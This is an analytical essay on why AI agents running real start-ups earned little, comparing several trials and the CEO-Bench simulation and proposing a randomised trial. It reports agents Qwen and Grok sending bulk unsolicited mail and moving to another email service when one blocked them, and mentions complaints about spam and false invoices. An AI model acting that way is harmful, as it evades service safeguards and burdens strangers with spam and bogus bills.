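Lack of time does not seem to fully explain the Bottleneck Labs agents' poor results. Three days is very short for a new business, and the group stopped two of the agents early. But most of the agents were idle for much of the time they had, and Fable made sales in a trial only five hours longer. More time has not reliably helped in other experiments, even with months for HurumoAI and about half a year for the radio stations.

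*I'm Giving 7 AI Coding Agents $100 Each to Build a Startup* describes a race in which each agent has 12 weeks to build a business that earns money and can ask a person for help with things like domain names and Stripe. *AI Startup Race Week 1* reports that in the first week the agents built 764 pages, including 591 blog posts, and attracted 12 users, all of them for one agent's product. They earned nothing and spent $70 of their combined $700. They might do better in the remaining 11 weeks, but in the first they put nearly all their effort into making things rather than finding out whether anybody wanted them.

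Blocked accounts were a real obstacle. The GutCheck agent ran into repeated barriers before it had done anything objectionable. LinkedIn banned every HurumoAI agent with a profile, including Kyle, who had more than 300 connections. *Cycle #96*, a post-mortem of an agent system that released 25 products, blames the system's failure on the lack of a verified human identity. That diagnosis comes from one project, with no comparison to a verified person selling the same products.

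In the August trial, though, the email services had good reason to block the agents, because Qwen and Grok were sending unwanted mail in bulk. When one service stopped them, they looked for another. An established company that did the same could also lose its accounts. The ban on cold outreach in Andon Labs' test may have helped the agents by pushing them towards advertising, where people who click have shown some interest. Fable and Neon were also newer models and had over three times as much capital, so the ban can't fully explain their results.

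Twelve people bought from companies that were only days old, so the lack of a reputation didn't make sales impossible, but it may have made them rarer. Visitors have reason to hesitate when a site has no reviews, which could explain some of the gap between Fable's 1.7 per cent and the usual 4 per cent. Weak product descriptions or badly aimed advertisements could explain the rest.

A simulation can test an agent's judgement of the market without spam filters or bot checks getting in the way. Princeton University researchers built CEO-Bench, in which an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The agent has to set prices, divide its advertising budget between channels and use cancellations and complaints to work out what customers want. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that most of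 the models went broke and that a simple set of rules with no AI beat nearly all of them.

So poor judgement can make an agent's company fail even when nobody blocks its accounts. But the test can't show that poor judgement explains the real failures. A simulated start-up with $1 million faces different decisions from a real one with $300, and the GutCheck agent couldn't reach customers, so it had hardly any chance to misjudge their demand.

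### A fairer comparison

None of these trials included people working with the same equipment and budget. To separate the explanations, testers could randomly assign new businesses to agents and to people with some business experience, and give half of each group new accounts and half accounts with a normal history. If people with new accounts also sold almost nothing, the agents' judgement would be a poor explanation for their failure. If established accounts raised sales for both agents and people, blocking or reputation would be part of the problem. Recording each business's weekly sales for 12 weeks would show whether time was the main constraint.

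The testers could also have people market some of the agents' products, and agents market some of the people's. If the agents' products sold well when people marketed them, the agents' weakness would be marketing rather than choosing what to sell. The people would need to be paid out of profits, since someone on a fixed wage has little reason to work as hard as an owner. Nobody should publicise the businesses until the trial ended, or curious readers would become customers.

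Such a trial would need dozens of businesses in each group. Fable sold something in four of its five companies and Neon in one of its five, but even if the two models were equally likely to make a sale, a gap at least that wide would appear about 20% of the time.

Bottleneck Labs is unlikely to run it. Etailment reports that, after the complaints about spam and invoices, the group plans to keep future experiments in simulated environments. Simulations would protect strangers from false bills, but they would also replace the real customers the agents had failed to find.
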